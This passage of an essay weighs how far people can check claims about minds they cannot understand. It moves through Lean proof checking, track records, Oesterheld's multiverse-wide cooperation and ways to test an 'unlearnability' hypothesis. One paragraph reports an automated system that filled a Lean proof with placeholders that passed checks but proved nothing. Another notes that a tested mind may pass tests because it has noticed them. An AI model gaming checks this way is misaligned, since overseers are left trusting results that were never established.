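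People have to rely on reading to check those proofs, which did not always help. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that he would have rejected it immediately as a journal editor. Others were more impressed. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release began a new era in mathematics, and Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he had looked at cited other people's work better.

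These papers are only weak evidence that humans can't understand the model's mathematics, because mathematicians had only just received them and some were badly written. But they show that, in practice, mathematicians can check a proof without understanding it. With a Lean proof, they can be confident of a result long before any of them can explain it.

However, a computer can check only the statement that someone gives it. "Every odd multiple of four is a perfect square" is formally true, because there are no odd multiples of four. Someone who made a similar slip in a complicated definition could get a valid proof of a statement that is true only because nothing fits the definition.

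*Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes a real example. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A research team then asked an automated system to write the proof in Lean. The proof needed a branch of number theory that nobody had yet added to Lean's library, so the system filled the gap with placeholders that passed the computer's checks but proved nothing. Another team produced a valid formal proof, but only by assuming two deep theorems that they had not proved in Lean. Mathematicians have good reason to believe those theorems, but the computer's check doesn't cover them.

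The same gaps would appear in a formal proof about a mind. Suppose aliens gave us a program that they said was a complete copy of one of their minds, with a proof that it never deceives anyone. A computer could check the proof, but we would still have to find out whether the program matched the aliens talking to us, and whether the formal definition of "deceives" covered everything we would call deception. If the aliens thought, as aAlice does, that polite agreement couldn't deceive anyone, their definition would probably leave it out.

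### Whether a good record is enough

In a 2009 paper on computer simulations, the philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person if she doesn't know everything about it that matters for judging its results. It is essentially opaque to her if she could never know all of this because of the kind of being she is. A weather simulation, for example, may carry out more calculations in a second than anyone could check in a lifetime.

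These two kinds of opacity are close to the weak and strong hypotheses. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in 2018 that people can still be justified in trusting an opaque simulation if it reliably gives correct results. To judge its reliability, they would look at tests of the program, whether different models agree, its history of successes and failures, and the judgement of experts. People trusted aspirin in much the same way for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

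We can use a method's track record to judge how often it fails. A method that fails in 1% of cases has only about a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent cases without a failure. So if a method succeeds in all 300, we have good reason to think that it fails less than about 1% of the time on cases of the same kind.

This reasoning works for weather forecasts because everyone can see whether it rained. It also requires a complete record. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve as well as those it solved, and without the failures outsiders can't tell which kinds of problem the model can't solve. Finally, new cases must resemble the old ones, which may not be true of a mind that has noticed the tests and has a reason to pass them.

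The first requirement is hardest to meet for a claim about what an alien wants. If aAlice correctly predicted what humans would say about her help 300 times in a row, her record would show that she was good at predicting their words, but not how often she had given them what they wanted.

### Minds that nobody can observe

If the universe is large enough, it probably contains minds we can never test, in civilisations so far away that their light will never reach us. In a 2017 paper on what he calls multiverse-wide cooperation, Caspar Oesterheld argued that we may still have reason to cooperate with them.

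He argues that some distant beings probably make decisions much as we do. If so, our choosing to help beings with other values is evidence that similar beings elsewhere are choosing to help us. If each side can sometimes promote the other's values more easily than its own, everyone may do better by cooperating, even though nobody can send a message or find out what happened.

Suppose two civilisations can each produce either 3 units of what they value or 5 units of what the other values. Each gets 3 units if both work for themselves and 5 if both work for each other. If their choices are certain to match, both do better by cooperating.

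But each civilisation has to guess what the other values. Let q be the probability that a guess is wrong, and suppose misdirected help is worthless. A civilisation can then expect 5(1 − q) from cooperation, which is more than 3 only if q is below 0.4. If misdirected help does as much harm as correct help does good, the civilisation can expect 5(1 − q) − 5q, which is more than 3 only if q is below 0.2.

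Anyone can check this arithmetic, and nothing we could learn about aliens would change it. But the arithmetic doesn't show whether its assumptions are true of any real civilisation, so different parts of an argument like Oesterheld's need different kinds of support.

| Claim | How people could check it |
|---|---|
| If choices match and guesses are good enough, cooperation pays | By logic and arithmetic |
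| Evolved creatures usually compete for energy and other scarce resources | By comparing separate lineages on Earth and running simulated evolution |
| Beings who reason alike tend to choose alike | By experiments on people and computer programs, though not on the distant beings |
| A particular distant civilisation wants more music | No known way |

Neither experiments nor observations of the aliens would settle a further, philosophical dispute, though people can examine the arguments on both sides. Some decision theorists think a choice can only be rational because of what it causes. Since our choice can't affect a civilisation beyond the reach of light, they would deny that matching choices give us any reason to cooperate.

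Claims about general pressures, such as natural selection, are the most useful middle ground. Octopuses and humans evolved their eyes separately, which suggests that species facing the same problem often evolve good eyes. Minsky's argument that intelligent beings will share basic ideas of number and goals is the same type of claim. We may be able to infer from such arguments that most civilisations want resources, but we can infer much less about what they want them for.

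Oesterheld's argument depends on estimating the values of civilisations in general, not those of any particular one. An insurer can similarly predict how many houses will burn down without knowing which, but it has records of thousands of fires. We know of only one planet with a civilisation, and only because we live on it. Oesterheld suggests studying how values evolve and what people who accept this kind of reasoning value. This is a sensible start, but we can't learn from it how unusual humans are, so nobody can say with much confidence whether q is above or below 0.4.

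### From unlearnable minds to uncheckable reasoning

Someone might conclude from the unlearnability hypothesis that all reasoning about unknown minds is idle speculation. They would argue that some minds are unlearnable and an unknown mind might be one of them, so we can't check any claim about it.

A mind might be unlearnable as a whole even if many claims about it were easy to check. Similarly, the explorers couldn't predict the keyed box, but they could have tested any key that someone offered them. Checking conditional claims, such as the arithmetic of cooperation, doesn't even require access to the mind.

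The sceptic is right about a narrower set of claims. We can't check what a particular civilisation values if we have no contact with it. We also can't check what an alien wants if all our evidence depends on its statements and we don't know when it is sincere.

We could misunderstand an alien species even if it passed every test we have. Suppose that all alien species would pass our tests, but that we would misunderstand what one in ten of them wanted. If a new species passed, there would be a 10% chance that we had misunderstood it, though we wouldn't know that figure. A thousand more tests of the same type wouldn't change the chance, because the species we understood and the species we misunderstood would all pass them. We could reduce it only with a new type of test that gave different results for the two groups.

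Whether the risk of misunderstanding should stop us depends on what we plan to do. A 10% chance might be acceptable for a trade in metals, which either side could end, but it would be far too high for a decision to reorganize the aliens' society for their own good.

### Whether anyone could test the hypothesis

One reading of the weak hypothesis is that at least one possible alien mind is too hard to learn in reasonable time. Learning any number of minds would not refute this, because there could always be a harder one. This reading is also not very interesting, because someone could build a creature whose every decision depended on a cryptographic function with a secret key, and cryptographers would already expect it to be unlearnable.

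A claim that a mind is beyond human comprehension would be more useful if it named the mind, the learners, their tools, the time allowed and the standard of understanding. Success within that time would refute the claim. Failure would support it for those learners, but someone could always object that they had overlooked a simple idea. Researchers could rarely rule that out, because Chaitin's theorem makes it generally impossible to prove that a long record has no short description. Ventris deciphered Linear B about fifty years after Evans found it, and a sceptic in 1950 might have thought nobody ever would.

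Success might be hard to recognise too, for the reason that worried Armstrong. If the learners said they understood the aliens, somebody would have to check. One simple precaution would be for two teams to study the aliens separately and compare their conclusions. If they disagreed about what the aliens wanted, at least one team would be wrong, but agreement wouldn't prove them right, because both teams might have made the same mistake as a result of being human.

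Researchers could avoid some of this uncertainty by asking people to guess the goals of artificial agents whose goals the researchers already know. They could score those guesses much as Shah and his colleagues scored their program's guesses. To study unlearnability, they could make a series of agents, each differing from humans in one more respect, such as when it is sincere or which mistakes it makes, and measure how long people take to learn how to help each one.

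The trend would matter more than any single result. If the first agent took a week to understand and each new difference added another week, an agent with 20 differences would take 20 weeks. If each new difference doubled the time, it would take about 10,000 years. Steady growth would count against the weak hypothesis and doubling would support it, at least for minds of the type the researchers had built. A real alien might differ from us in ways the researchers hadn't thought to include.
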